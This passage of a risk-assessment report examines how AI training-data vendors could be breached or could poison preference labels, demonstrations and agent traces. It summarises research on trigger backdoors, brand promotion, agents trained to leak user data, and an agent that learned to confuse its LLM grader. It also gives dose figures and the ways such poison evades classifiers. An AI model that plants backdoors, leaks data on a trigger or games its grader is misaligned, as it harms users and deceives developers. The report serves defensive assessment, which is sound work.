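The attackers' motives are better evidence. Lapsus$ makes money by threatening to publish or sell what it steals, and changing labels would earn it nothing. The LiteLLM malware collected credentials, and nobody has described any part of it that searched for training data to alter. Theft alone would explain everything known about the case.

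Still, the malware searched for cloud keys and database passwords, which often allow the holder to change data. If the intruder found such a key at Mercor, they could have used the same six days of access to alter a batch before delivery. A buyer of stolen credentials might also have had different aims from the thief. Alteration seems unlikely here, but the public record doesn't rule it out.

Mercor could use its storage logs to determine whether the intruder altered customer data, provided that the logs record changes as well as downloads and that the intruder could not edit them. It could also compare current files with backups made before March 24. According to Teiss, Mercor gave each customer findings specific to that customer, so some developers may already know the answer. A developer whose vendor has been breached should ask which credentials the intruder held, whether any of them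 gave write access to the developer's data, and what the intruder wrote with them. A statement that no customer data was downloaded would not answer these questions, even if it were true.

### Valid credentials and silent alerts

Logs help only if someone can tell an intruder's activity from the vendor's. This was difficult in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies and does not label data. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) collects the notices from Fireworks and its customers.

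Fireworks, an Uber vendor, discovered on October 6 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The next day, an attacker used valid Fireworks credentials to read driver's license data in cloud storage that Uber had set up for Fireworks. This did not trigger Uber's alerts. Uber learned of the problem on October 9, when Fireworks reported it, and then cut the connection.

An alert for failed logins or unknown accounts will miss an intruder with a working key. Heavy traffic doesn't reliably reveal an intruder using a labeling vendor's key either, because vendors' accounts download many prompts and upload many labels every day. The developer can make misuse easier to notice by accepting a vendor's key only from the vendor's own network and by limiting each key to one project. An attacker who has taken over a machine inside that network would still pass the network check.

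A key that the code editor Cursor had issued to Fireworks opened storage containing records of AI coding agents at work, and some of those records included other credentials that nobody had removed. According to David, the theft of those credentials led to a tampered extension for the coding tool Claude Code, which Cursor's servers distributed for about 11 hours on October 29. The same could happen at a labeling vendor whose annotators grade coding agents, if the transcripts contain working passwords. David cautions that no company has confirmed that a single intruder was behind all the incidents.

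### Why one failure reaches several developers

Mercor worked for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so an intruder in its systems might have been able to compare the plans of four competitors, which no single developer's systems would have allowed. Annotation vendors concentrate this information because their large pools of experts and experience with similar projects attract rival developers.

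Altered data could spread in the same way. An attacker who controlled a vendor's delivery system could change batches for several developers, and each would see only its own. A developer that noticed a few odd labels might blame careless annotators. The developers might recognize a pattern if they compared their batches, but competitors are reluctant to show one another their training data.

A vendor that serves several customers can give each one separate storage with separate keys, so that a thief with one key reaches only one customer's data. Customers get much of the same protection when the labeling is done on their own platforms. A large vendor can also afford better security staff than three small ones. The important question for a developer is whether any one account, including an administrator's, can reach every customer's data at once.

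Splitting an order among vendors helps less if they all run the same software. Suppose each of the three vendors in the illustrative purchase has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all three are breached is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose all three install the same library without pinning its version, and there is a 2% chance, or 1 in 50, that a poisoned release breaches them all. Each vendor's total risk is still 5% if its chance of a breach from other causes is about 3.1%.

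| Illustrative yearly risk | Independent breaches | Shared library |
|---|---|---|
| Any particular vendor | 5% | 5% |
| At least one of the three | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 2.0% |

With the shared library, the developer is less likely to have at least one vendor breached in a given year but 160 times as likely to have all three breached. Assessing the vendors one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each still has a 5% risk.

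The attack on LiteLLM, a shared software package, exposed more than 2,500 companies, according to CX Today's *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (2026). On October 21, after LiteLLM had rebuilt its release system, that system published another compromised version, 1.107.0 (Dholakia, Jaffer and Jensen, *Contained*, 2026). This time the compromised version also reached the container registries that distribute LiteLLM's Docker images. A data vendor that had switched to Docker because Docker users were unaffected in March could have installed it from those registries.

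After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned to make their build system wait before accepting new versions of other people's packages. Data vendors could do the same. A one-day wait would have kept out both versions of LiteLLM from the March attack, which PyPI had deleted by that afternoon. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a vendor needs a way to install an urgent fix early, once someone has examined it.

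## What control of a vendor gives an attacker

One dishonest annotator can corrupt only the items assigned to them, and a reviewer can overrule a bad label or two honest annotators can outvote it. Someone who controls the vendor chooses the reviewers, counts the votes and keeps the records that the developer would need for an investigation. That person could be the owner, an employee with an administrator's account, or an intruder who has stolen one, and the vendor's checks on its annotators do little to stop any of them.

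### From import to export

Work on the warfarin pair begins when the vendor imports the prompt, the two answers, the instructions and the list of permitted labels into its annotation software. Anyone who controls the import can leave out prompts, add their own or rewrite the instructions. They can also alter the answers, so that the pharmacist honestly judges text the developer's model didn't write. According to Encord's *Roles and Permissions*, part of the manual for one annotation platform, only a project's administrators can attach a dataset or switch the list of labels.

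Team managers and administrators decide who works on each item. A dishonest manager could send a few chosen items to accomplices and the rest to honest annotators, and the vendor's average quality would barely change. Managers who can recognize gold questions (items with known answers, used to measure quality) could send those to their best annotators.

While labeling, an annotator can deliberately choose the wrong answer, paste in a chatbot's text or skip an item. A manager can also invent annotators. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes attackers who run many worker accounts. If the fake accounts agree, the system may reject an honest worker who disagrees.

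The review meant to catch all this gives the reviewer a great deal of power. In one type of review described in Encord's *Consensus Workflows*, the reviewer sees every annotator's labels, picks the best ones, and can edit them or add new ones. By default, someone who is both an annotator and a reviewer can review their own work. Items that the reviewer rejects go to an archive and nobody can reopen them, so a reviewer could remove an inconvenient item by rejecting it. The export contains only the labels the reviewer marked as best, so the developer would not see that other annotators had disagreed.

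When several people label an item, the software has to combine their labels. Snorkel AI's *Aggregate annotations* describes a simple majority vote, in which a label chosen by six annotators beats one chosen by four. In Labelbox, the first set of labels entered counts as the consensus until a reviewer picks another. Reviewers can also turn the winning labels into benchmarks, the answer key for measuring other annotators. If a false label became a benchmark, honest annotators who labeled the item correctly would be marked wrong.

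Other systems give more weight to annotators with a good record. Amazon Web Services' *Annotation consolidation* describes a service, now closed to new customers, that estimates each worker's reliability from their labels. Customers could also write their own code for combining labels, and whoever writes that code decides the final label. Weighting works well against careless annotators but less well against a dishonest manager. *AVeCQ* (2023), a design for anonymous crowdsourcing, acknowledges that whoever sets the tasks could collude with workers to inflate their quality scores.

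Finally, someone exports the results to a file. Anyone who can edit that file before delivery can change a label, delete an item or replace one annotator's ID with another's. The annotation software may still have the original records. Label Studio Enterprise, for example, logs who labeled what and when, according to its maker, HumanSignal. But the vendor's administrators control access to the log, and a developer that receives only the file has nothing to compare it with.

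### Four positions

An annotator who judges preference pairs can reverse a preference but can't change the answers being compared. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker with the same limits, who can flip labels in a fixed dataset but can't add new comparisons. Annotators who write demonstrations have much more freedom, because the model learns to imitate their words.

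A team reviewer makes the final decision on the work of several annotators and doesn't need their cooperation. HumanSignal's *User roles and permissions* lists updating other people's annotations among a reviewer's ordinary tasks.

A dishonest subcontractor controls both its annotators and its reviewers. In the illustrative purchase, subcontractor D could mislead its staff with altered instructions. If the developer also buys prompts and answers from D, D can create whole pairs to suit its purpose. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyzes this stronger attacker, who generates new preference data to push a model toward a chosen behavior. D still can't alter the work of A, C or B's own staff, and B might notice something odd before passing D's work on.

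The operator of the vendor's platform has the most power. At vendor B, the operator controls everything B delivers, including D's work. In Encord, administrators and team managers belong to every annotation stage, and a project can't exclude them. An operator can also search the whole order for one topic, target only that material, and leave the rest alone.

In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) built a platform that reversed labels in a customer's preference data. Their hypothetical customer wanted to train a model to produce less hate speech and supplied 6,192 preference pairs. The platform used a classifier to find the quarter of the pairs that contained hate speech, then reversed some or all of their labels. When it reversed all of them, one reward model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1%, and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. A customer who had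 never seen the clean result might not notice drops of that size. Customers with other goals would have their labels left alone and could sincerely recommend the platform.

The experiment used models with fewer than a billion parameters, far smaller than commercial chatbots. The platform also trained the models, which an annotation vendor normally doesn't do. But a vendor's operator could find and flip labels the same way before delivering the data.

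Some developers avoid much of this risk by running the platform themselves, as Mercor says many of its customers do. The vendor then no longer controls data import and export, but it usually still chooses the workers.

### What the attacker might want

A competitor or an angry employee might simply want to make the data worse. This is the easiest aim to achieve and probably the easiest to notice, because a model trained on many scrambled labels performs badly on ordinary tests. But the developer may never find out whether the bad labels were sabotage. NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025) warns that data from third parties may be inaccurate by accident or through malice.

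Slanting a model's answers is harder to notice. Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to favor one brand of painkiller. When two answers are both medically sound, the attacker's annotators could choose the one that mentions the brand. Each choice would be defensible, so a reviewer who read only a few would find no errors and would have to compare hundreds to see the slant.

A backdoor requires training items that contain the trigger. An annotator who only chooses between answers has to use a name or phrase already in the developer's prompts as the trigger, while someone who writes demonstrations or controls the data import can insert a trigger themselves. A risk assessor should therefore ask who can add text as well as who can change labels.

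An attacker might also want the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how altered demonstrations and altered preference data could each contribute to this. If the attacker also uses a trigger, the model can still refuse during ordinary safety tests. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that altered preference data can also make a model more likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads.

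*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* also points out that a model trained with rule-based scores isn't exposed to poisoned preference labels, because the training uses none. But a developer that buys its training environments from a vendor also buys the scoring rules, so an attacker who controls the vendor can write a grader that rewards the wrong behavior.

Graders can fail without an attacker. During training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a test of AI agents, an agent learned to produce output so confusing that the language model grading it accepted wrong answers. The researchers fixed the problem with an extra check. An attacker could deliberately leave a similar weakness in a grader and later call it a bug.

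The harm a faulty grader does depends on whether its errors follow a pattern. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes seemingly conflicting findings. In some experiments, training tolerated wrong verdicts at rates of up to 20%. In others, systematic errors delayed training, stalled it or made it collapse. A deliberate flaw would be systematic, so results on random errors are weak evidence that training would tolerate it.

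In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models exploited a strong grader less than a weak one, but they never stopped entirely. The strong grader agreed with a reference panel on 92% of judgments, and the weak one on 76 to 82%. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the grader before training, which means feeding it many generated answers to see whether it accepts bad ones. This could catch deliberate flaws as well as accidental ones, if someone other than the vendor runs the test.

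Test sets are also worth attacking, because the developer relies on them to catch other problems with the data or model. Leaking the questions to a rival is theft. Copying the questions and answers into the training data compromises label integrity and raises the model's scores without improving the model. An attacker who only reads the test set still learns which topics it leaves out. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise keeping training and evaluation data separate, and a developer can go further by buying them from different firms.

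All of these aims depend on the attacker having access. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies poisoned preference data for image generators, explicitly assumes, rather than establishes, that an attacker can reach the annotators. Similarly, the research shows what someone in control of an annotation vendor could do, but not how often anyone tries.

### Outvoting honest annotators

Buying several labels for each item is a common defense. Amazon Web Services set a default of three workers per item for sorting text into categories. CVAT, another maker of annotation software, explains that an error remains only if several people make the same mistake, which is much less likely than one person making it.

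Suppose the developer in the illustrative purchase now wants three labels for each of its 200,000 pairs, with the majority deciding. A share *p* of all the labels is malicious, and the platform assigns them at random. For now, assume that honest annotators always choose correctly. The attacker wins a pair when two or three of its labels are malicious. There are three ways to get exactly two, each with probability p²(1−p), and one way to get three, with probability p³:

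Attacker's share of pairs = 3p²(1−p) + p³

If a few colluding annotators supply 0.1% of the labels, the attacker wins about 3 pairs in a million, which is less than one pair in the whole order. If subcontractor D supplies 15% of the labels and all of them are malicious, the attacker wins about 6.1% of pairs, or 12,150. A lone annotator wins no pairs, because the software normally prevents one account from labeling the same pair twice.

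Honest annotators' mistakes help the attacker. Suppose an honest annotator chooses the wrong answer 20% of the time. Without an attack, the majority is wrong on 10.4% of pairs. With D's 15% added, the chance that any one label is wrong rises to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 32%, and the majority is wrong on 24.2% of pairs. The attack spoils about 27,500 more pairs than honest error alone would.

The formula also assumes that the labels on a pair are independent, so that one malicious label doesn't make the other two more likely to be malicious. This assumption fails when a vendor gives whole batches to one firm. If D supplies all three labels on 15% of the pairs, malicious labels still make up 15% of the total, but D decides the result for every one of those pairs.

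| How the attacker acts | Pairs decided, out of 200,000 |
|---|---|
| Colluding annotators supply 0.1% of labels, assigned at random | Fewer than 1 |
| D supplies 15% of labels, assigned at random | About 12,150 (6.1%) |
| D supplies all three labels on 15% of pairs | 30,000 (15%) |
| A platform operator edits the exported file | Any or all of the pairs in the file |

An operator who edits the export needs no votes, because the voting is already over.

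Even careful projects often get all their labels from one firm. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, three to five people judged each sample independently. But Scale AI supplied all the annotators for the general, science and coding parts, and a firm called Translated supplied all those for the multilingual part. Nothing suggests that either firm did anything wrong. The final preference was the average of the three scores that agreed most, so three colluding annotators out of five could have excluded the two honest scores. The project also excluded samples with wide disagreement from reward-model training, so one extreme score might have been enough to remove a sample that only three people judged.

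Annotators' labels can also lack independence inside an honest firm. Encord has an optional setting that shows later annotators the first person's labels, which makes them more likely to repeat that person's mistakes. Annotators who all read the same altered instructions will make the same mistake, however carefully they work.

A developer can't rely on split votes to reveal an attack, because annotators often disagree anyway. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators clearly disagreed over which answer was better on about 39% of pairs in a dataset with four judgments per pair. More sophisticated ways of combining labels don't remove the problem. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) presents an attack in which malicious workers blend in with normal ones while shifting the combined answer on chosen items.

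The developer could require the three labels on each pair to come from three unrelated firms. D could then cast only one vote per pair and would need an ally or another labeler's honest mistake to win. This works only if the developer knows which subcontractors the firms share. Using three firms also makes theft easier, because all three see every prompt. If the prompts contain secret product plans, a developer might reasonably use one firm and accept a greater risk of altered labels to reduce the risk of a leak.

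### A worksheet for the risk assessor

The assessor fills in the last column with the people or firms who hold each position and the number of items they can affect. For the subcontractor in the illustrative purchase, the entry would be "D: 6,000 demonstrations and 30,000 pairs". The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that whoever changes data sign the change, and that every version be kept in a ledger nobody can rewrite. Such signatures would expose an operator's later edits but not a label that was false from the start.

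| Position | Power | Visible sign | Control that would limit it | Who holds it, and over how many items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Choose false labels, write bad demonstrations, skip items | Unusual choices on one topic | Labels from other firms on the same items | |
| Team reviewer | Overrule annotators, edit labels, reject items | Many changes or rejections on one topic | A ban on reviewing one's own work, and delivery of the original labels with the final ones | |
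| Subcontractor | Alter instructions, direct a whole team, supply every vote on an item | Close agreement within the firm but not with other firms | Random assignment across unrelated firms | |
| Operator of the vendor's platform | Alter imports, assignments, votes, exports and logs | Delivered files that don't match signed original records | A platform run by the developer, or signatures whose keys the operator can't use | |
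| Author of a grader or test set | Reward wrong behavior, leak questions, copy answers into training data | High scores on answers that experts reject | Independent testing of the grader, and separate suppliers for training and test data | |

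## How much altered data changes a model

Subcontractor D could alter any of the 36,000 items it handles, but each altered item increases the risk of getting caught, so an attacker wants to change as few as possible. Researchers have estimated how many are needed by poisoning training data themselves and testing the resulting models. Their percentages are easy to misread, because 1% can mean 1% of all the training data or 1% of the examples on a single topic.

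### The reward model and the final model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who wants a chatbot to obey harmful requests whenever they contain a secret trigger. They took a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 preference pairs, in which annotators had marked the less harmful of two answers. They added the trigger to the prompt and switched the label in a random subset of the pairs, then trained reward models from Meta's Llama 2 family with 7 and 13 billion parameters (weights).

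Altering 212 of the pairs (0.5%) was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 73.3% to 42.5%, which is worse than chance. Without the trigger, it scored 74.5%, slightly better than a model trained on clean data, so a developer who tested the reward model only on ordinary prompts would not have noticed the problem.

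The chatbot was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned reward models to train chatbots with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The backdoor appeared in the chatbots only when they altered about 5% of the pairs, some 2,100, which is ten times as many as it took to corrupt the reward model. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chatbots needed about the same share of altered pairs.

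One reason for the gap is that during reinforcement learning the chatbot writes its own answers. The annotator can't give it harmful text to copy, and a reward model can't reward a harmful answer that the chatbot never writes. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method works despite some poisoned data because it already has to work when annotators disagree. A narrower attack, which altered only prompts about murder, succeeded with 3% of the data altered, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other harmful topics.

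The experiment assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning, which repeatedly exposed the chatbot to the trigger. Both assumptions help the attacker. A developer that wrote new prompts for that stage would probably be harder to attack this way.

### Promoting a name without a trigger

An attacker who wants to advertise a product does not need a backdoor. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, favorably or unfavorably. They had a language model write answers that did so but otherwise closely resembled the originals. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs to a set of 349,000 from Reddit (1%) and 2,000 to an Anthropic set of 44,000 (4.6%). They also added some of the same answers to the supervised fine-tuning data.

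The researchers attacked a language model with 11 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model generated 32 answers, the reward model picked the best, and the researchers trained the language model on the picked answers. They did this three times. They made 24 attempts, one for each combination of six names, two attitudes and two datasets. They counted 18 as successes, meaning that the mentions they wanted kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers.

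Ten of the twelve attempts at favorable mentions reached 95% or more. A real attacker would not want a rate that high, because users would soon notice a chatbot that praised Coca-Cola in answers on unrelated topics such as tax law. Unfavorable mentions were harder to produce. The poisoned reward models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary pairs, so testing them on those pairs would not have exposed the attack.

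Baumgärtner and colleagues also had a clean reward model choose among 32 answers from the poisoned language model. It rarely picked one with the promoted name until most of the answers contained it. They did not train the language model further on those choices, so the test only approximates what a clean reward model would do in practice. They still suggested getting reward-model data from a trusted source, or at least from a different one than the fine-tuning data.

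### Counts and percentages

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned items matters more than their percentage of the training data. If the percentage matters more, a developer can protect itself by buying more clean data. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

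For the study's largest experiments, researchers pretrained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

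Data vendors mostly sell material for post-training, so the fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

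However, the extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions. The researchers included as many proper refusals as poisoned examples in every training set, so half of the harmful requests taught the model to comply. The experiment shows that thousands of examples about cooking or grammar won't weaken a backdoor for harmful requests, but not whether thousands of additional refusals would.

Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behavior they trigger as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor they had planted to make a model switch from English to German.

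### Records of agents at work

AI agents learn from traces, which are step-by-step records of a person or program carrying out a task. A single bad action can go unnoticed among dozens of correct ones. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) altered traces so that when an agent trained on them met a trigger, it would send the user's data to an attacker's server and then finish its task normally.

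Adding 40 poisoned traces to the 4,000 clean ones used for a customer-service agent had no effect. Adding 80 produced an attack success rate of only 1%, but adding 100 produced 97%. An experimenter who stopped at 80 would have reported that the attack doesn't work. For a web-browsing agent with 45,000 training samples, the attack first had an effect at 225 poisoned samples, and its success rate reached 99% at 454, about 1% of the data.

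The poisoned agents trained to leak data completed about as many tasks as clean ones, so performance tests did not detect the poisoning. But a web agent trained to jump to the attacker's site did so 69% of the time and completed only 5% of its tasks, which any developer would notice.

Boisvert and colleagues ran four commercial or open safety classifiers over the poisoned data. None caught more than 8% of the malicious samples. The one that caught the most also flagged 52% of the clean customer-service data, apparently because it reacted to any address or card number.

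In another experiment, the researchers hid instructions in the websites and tools that a stronger AI model used while recording traces, rather than altering the dataset directly. The stronger model followed the instructions, and models trained on its traces learned to do the same. Training raised the rate at which the customer-service agent followed the hidden instructions from 17% to 100%, and the web agent's rate from 41% to 92%. A vendor that sells a developer a training environment, such as a copy of a shopping site, could therefore poison traces that the developer records itself.

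### Poisoning two stages of training

A developer usually trains a model on demonstrations first and preference pairs afterward, so the second stage can strengthen or undo the effects of altered data in the first. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tracked one backdoor through both stages in Llama 3 8B and in the 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.

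They began with 24,500 demonstrations, of which 20,000 were ordinary instructions and 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. They altered some of the refusals so that the model would comply if the request contained the trigger. Altering 2% of the refusals (90 examples, or 0.37% of all the demonstrations) was enough for the model to comply with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger, and with almost none of those without it. This partly answers the question that Souly and colleagues left open, because the backdoor worked even though 98% of the refusals were clean.

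The researchers then ran preference training on the unaltered Anthropic dataset from Rando and Tramèr's experiment. The attack success rate fell to near zero in all four models, whether the researchers used DPO or a reward model with PPO. In the smallest model, DPO on the unaltered data removed all visible effect of the attack, even when the researchers had earlier altered 4% of the refusals.

The backdoor survived when the researchers also altered some of the preference pairs, using the same trigger. The table gives their DPO results for the smallest model, measured on 250 harmful requests. The item counts assume they used all roughly 42,500 pairs.

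| Refusals altered | Preference pairs altered | Total items | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | None | 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (about 640) | 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (about 850) | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% (about 23) | 1% (about 425) | 450 | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (about 210) | 300 | 60.8% |

The paper treats 0.5% of the refusals plus 1% of the pairs as the same budget as 1.5% of the pairs, and concludes that splitting the budget works better. But those percentages have different denominators, and the split attack used about 30% fewer items, which makes the result more striking. On the other hand, 92.8% and 100% are only 18 requests apart, and a second training run might have narrowed the difference. The paper also describes the last row as a larger budget that achieved less, but that attack used a third fewer items than the split attack that reached 100%.

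With PPO, altering 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect if the demonstrations were clean, and altering the demonstrations alone had almost no effect either. Altering both produced high attack success in the larger models, but the smallest Qwen3 model resisted the attack even when the researchers altered 10% of the pairs.

This seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr, whose backdoor reached the chatbot once they had altered 5% of the pairs. But for simplicity, they had also put the altered data into supervised fine-tuning, so their attack also covered both stages. They wrote that the attack works with clean fine-tuning data too. The 2026 experiments suggest otherwise, but they used newer models and different training settings, so the disagreement remains open.

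### Whether clean training removes the backdoor

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* concludes that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it. Most of its experiments can't establish this. In the runs where the backdoor survived, the preference data contained poison, so the model never went through clean preference training.

A three-stage run is a better test. The researchers altered the demonstrations, trained the model with clean DPO, and then used PPO with a reward model trained on data in which 5% of the pairs were altered. The poisoned reward model might have revived a backdoor that was only dormant after DPO, but it largely failed to do so in both Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. When the researchers altered the DPO pairs instead of the demonstrations, the backdoor persisted to the end. The clean DPO stage therefore gave substantial protection against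 the altered demonstrations, at least against this way of reviving the backdoor.

Later training helps only if it discourages what the attacker planted. The preference pairs in these experiments taught the model to avoid harmful answers, the opposite of what the backdoor did. Agents may not get this kind of correction. Boisvert and colleagues took a customer-service agent trained on 5% poisoned traces and trained it further with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that favors attempts scoring above their group's average. After three passes over 200 clean tasks, the agent's task success rose from 35% to 45%, but its attack success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training rewarded the agent for finishing the task, which it could do while leaking data.

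Training agents to imitate clean traces didn't help much either. In other runs, the researchers first poisoned agents heavily, altering 25 to 50% of their training data. After further training on thousands of clean examples, the agents still leaked data more than 90% of the time when the trigger appeared.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that GRPO removes one way to poison a model because it uses no preference labels that an attacker could alter. The paper bases this on reasoning, not a test, and notes an exception for decentralized training, in which computers that the developer doesn't control generate some of the attempts. Any poison in the demonstrations used earlier in training could still affect a model trained with GRPO.

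### Attackers who don't know each other

The combined attacks described so far involved one attacker who used the same trigger at both stages. The researchers also simulated two attackers who did not know about each other and chose different triggers. In a test on Llama 3 8B, they altered 1% of the refusals for the first attacker and 1% of the DPO pairs for the second. A clean reward model scored the chatbot's answers to harmful requests, with lower scores for more harmful answers.

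| Trigger in the request | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.14 |
| The demonstration attacker's | 0.44 |
| The preference attacker's | −5.23 |

When a request contained both triggers, the scores were similar to those for the preference attacker's trigger alone. When the researchers used PPO instead and altered 3% of the reward model's pairs, the demonstration attacker's trigger had no measurable effect and the preference attacker's trigger had very little.

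Two dishonest suppliers who do not coordinate therefore gain little from each other's altered data. To get the strong combined effect, they would have to agree on a trigger, or one of them would have to supply both kinds of data.

### Buying both kinds of data from one vendor

Every supplier in the illustrative purchase could plant the same trigger at both stages, because A, B and C each sell demonstrations and preference pairs for the same model, and so does D, without the developer's knowledge. Dividing the order by volume limited how much data each could alter but gave all of them access to both stages.

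The developer could divide the order by stage instead, with A writing all the demonstrations and B and C labeling all the pairs. No vendor could then reinforce its own poison, unless A also used D as a subcontractor. But each vendor would do a larger share of its stage. If B and C kept their 30:20 ratio, B would be responsible for 120,000 pairs and D would label half of them. Those 60,000 pairs would be 30% of the total, up from 15%.

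Whether separating the stages is worth doubling D's share of the pairs depends on the training method. With DPO, an attacker who controlled only the pairs still succeeded by altering 1.5 to 2% of them, so the harm from doubling D's share could outweigh the benefit of separation. With a reward model and PPO, altering only the pairs achieved almost nothing at 5%, so separation looks more valuable.

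In either case, the more trusted supplier should label the preference pairs, because clean pairs suppressed a backdoor from the demonstrations. A developer that can't afford to label all of its pairs in-house could at least label those about harmful requests. The experiments used only pairs of this kind, and nobody has shown that pairs on other subjects have the same effect.

### Doses in the illustrative purchase

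To convert a dose from an experiment into a supplier's share, the assessor divides it by the fraction of the order that the supplier handles:

Share of the supplier's items altered = share of the whole order altered ÷ supplier's share of the order

D handles 15% of the original order, so to alter 1% of all the pairs, it must alter 1% ÷ 15%, or 6.7%, of its own. D's 60 annotators wrote an average of 100 demonstrations and judged an average of 500 pairs each, so 6.7% of its pairs is about four annotators' work.

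| Dose in the whole order | Items | Share of D's items | D's annotators needed, if each alters everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of demonstrations | 200 | 3.3% | 2 |
| 0.5% of pairs | 1,000 | 3.3% | 2 |
| 1% of pairs | 2,000 | 6.7% | 4 |
| 5% of pairs | 10,000 | 33.3% | 20 |

The table assumes that percentages carry over between datasets. If the number of altered pairs matters instead, D would need to alter far fewer. Rando and Tramèr's 5% was about 2,100 pairs, which is 1.1% of this order and 7% of D's pairs. The 1% in the successful split attack was about 425 pairs, fewer than one annotator usually produces.

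The evidence that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples comes from pretraining text and demonstrations. The little evidence on preference pairs suggests otherwise. When Rando and Tramèr trained a chatbot for two passes on data with 3% poison, the attack worked less well than it had with 5%, although the chatbot had been trained on more poisoned prompts in total. They inferred that the percentage matters more than the total number. Because this evidence is thin, an assessor should plan for the smaller numbers.

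For demonstrations, the choice of denominator also matters. Suppose that 4,500 of the 40,000 demonstrations in the order are refusals and that D writes 15% of them, or 675. D would have to alter 90 refusals to reach the dose that worked in the 2026 experiments. That is 13% of its refusals but 1.5% of all its demonstrations. An assessor who looked at D's delivery as a whole would underestimate how concentrated the attack is.

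### Do the results apply to commercial models?

The models in these experiments are small by commercial standards. The largest, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, appears only in the agent study. But larger size gave little protection in the experiments that varied it. With 200 poisoned traces, a 3-billion-parameter agent leaked data 47% of the time, while agents with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters each leaked it more than 99% of the time. With PPO, only the smallest Qwen3 model resisted.

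A better reason for doubt is that commercial training is more elaborate. Developers may put a model through several rounds of preference training and reinforcement learning, then hire people to try to make it misbehave. None of the experiments reproduced these steps, and the strong effect of a single clean DPO stage suggests that they could matter a great deal.

The researchers also did little to filter the data. In the refusal experiment, the altered examples had answers that complied with harmful requests, in a set that should have contained only refusals, so a developer that checked whether each answer was a refusal would probably find most of the 90. Switched preference labels are harder to filter, because safety data is supposed to contain harmful requests and harmful answers, and honest annotators often disagree about which answer is better. The four classifiers missed more than 90%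 of the agent traces that the researchers altered directly. One of them caught 69% of the web traces poisoned through hidden instructions without flagging any clean ones, but that would still have left more than 350 poisoned traces in the training data. When the researchers altered the data directly, 225 had been enough for a first effect.

The preference experiments used fixed public datasets, whose answers came from other models or from Reddit users. Developers often collect pairs in rounds instead, and annotators compare answers from the latest version of the developer's own model. Honest annotators in a later round might correct a backdoor from an earlier one, but a dishonest vendor would see how the model was changing and could adapt. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their attack might behave differently when data is collected this way, and no experiment described here tested this.

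In all of these studies, the researchers altered the data themselves. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that how practical this is has been studied less than attacks through the public web. None of the vendor incidents described earlier is a confirmed case of poisoning. The Roomba photographs, Scale's public documents and the Mercor breach all involved exposed or stolen data. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor passes ordinary tests and a developer that discovered one would have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

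## Paying vendors so that quality failures come to light

A firm that supplies bad labels may only be trying to save money. Subcontractor D could have its annotators rush through the preference pairs, or let a chatbot choose, and the developer would still receive a complete delivery in the right format. The way the developer pays affects how tempting these shortcuts are and whether a vendor that discovers bad work will admit it.

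### Hidden effort

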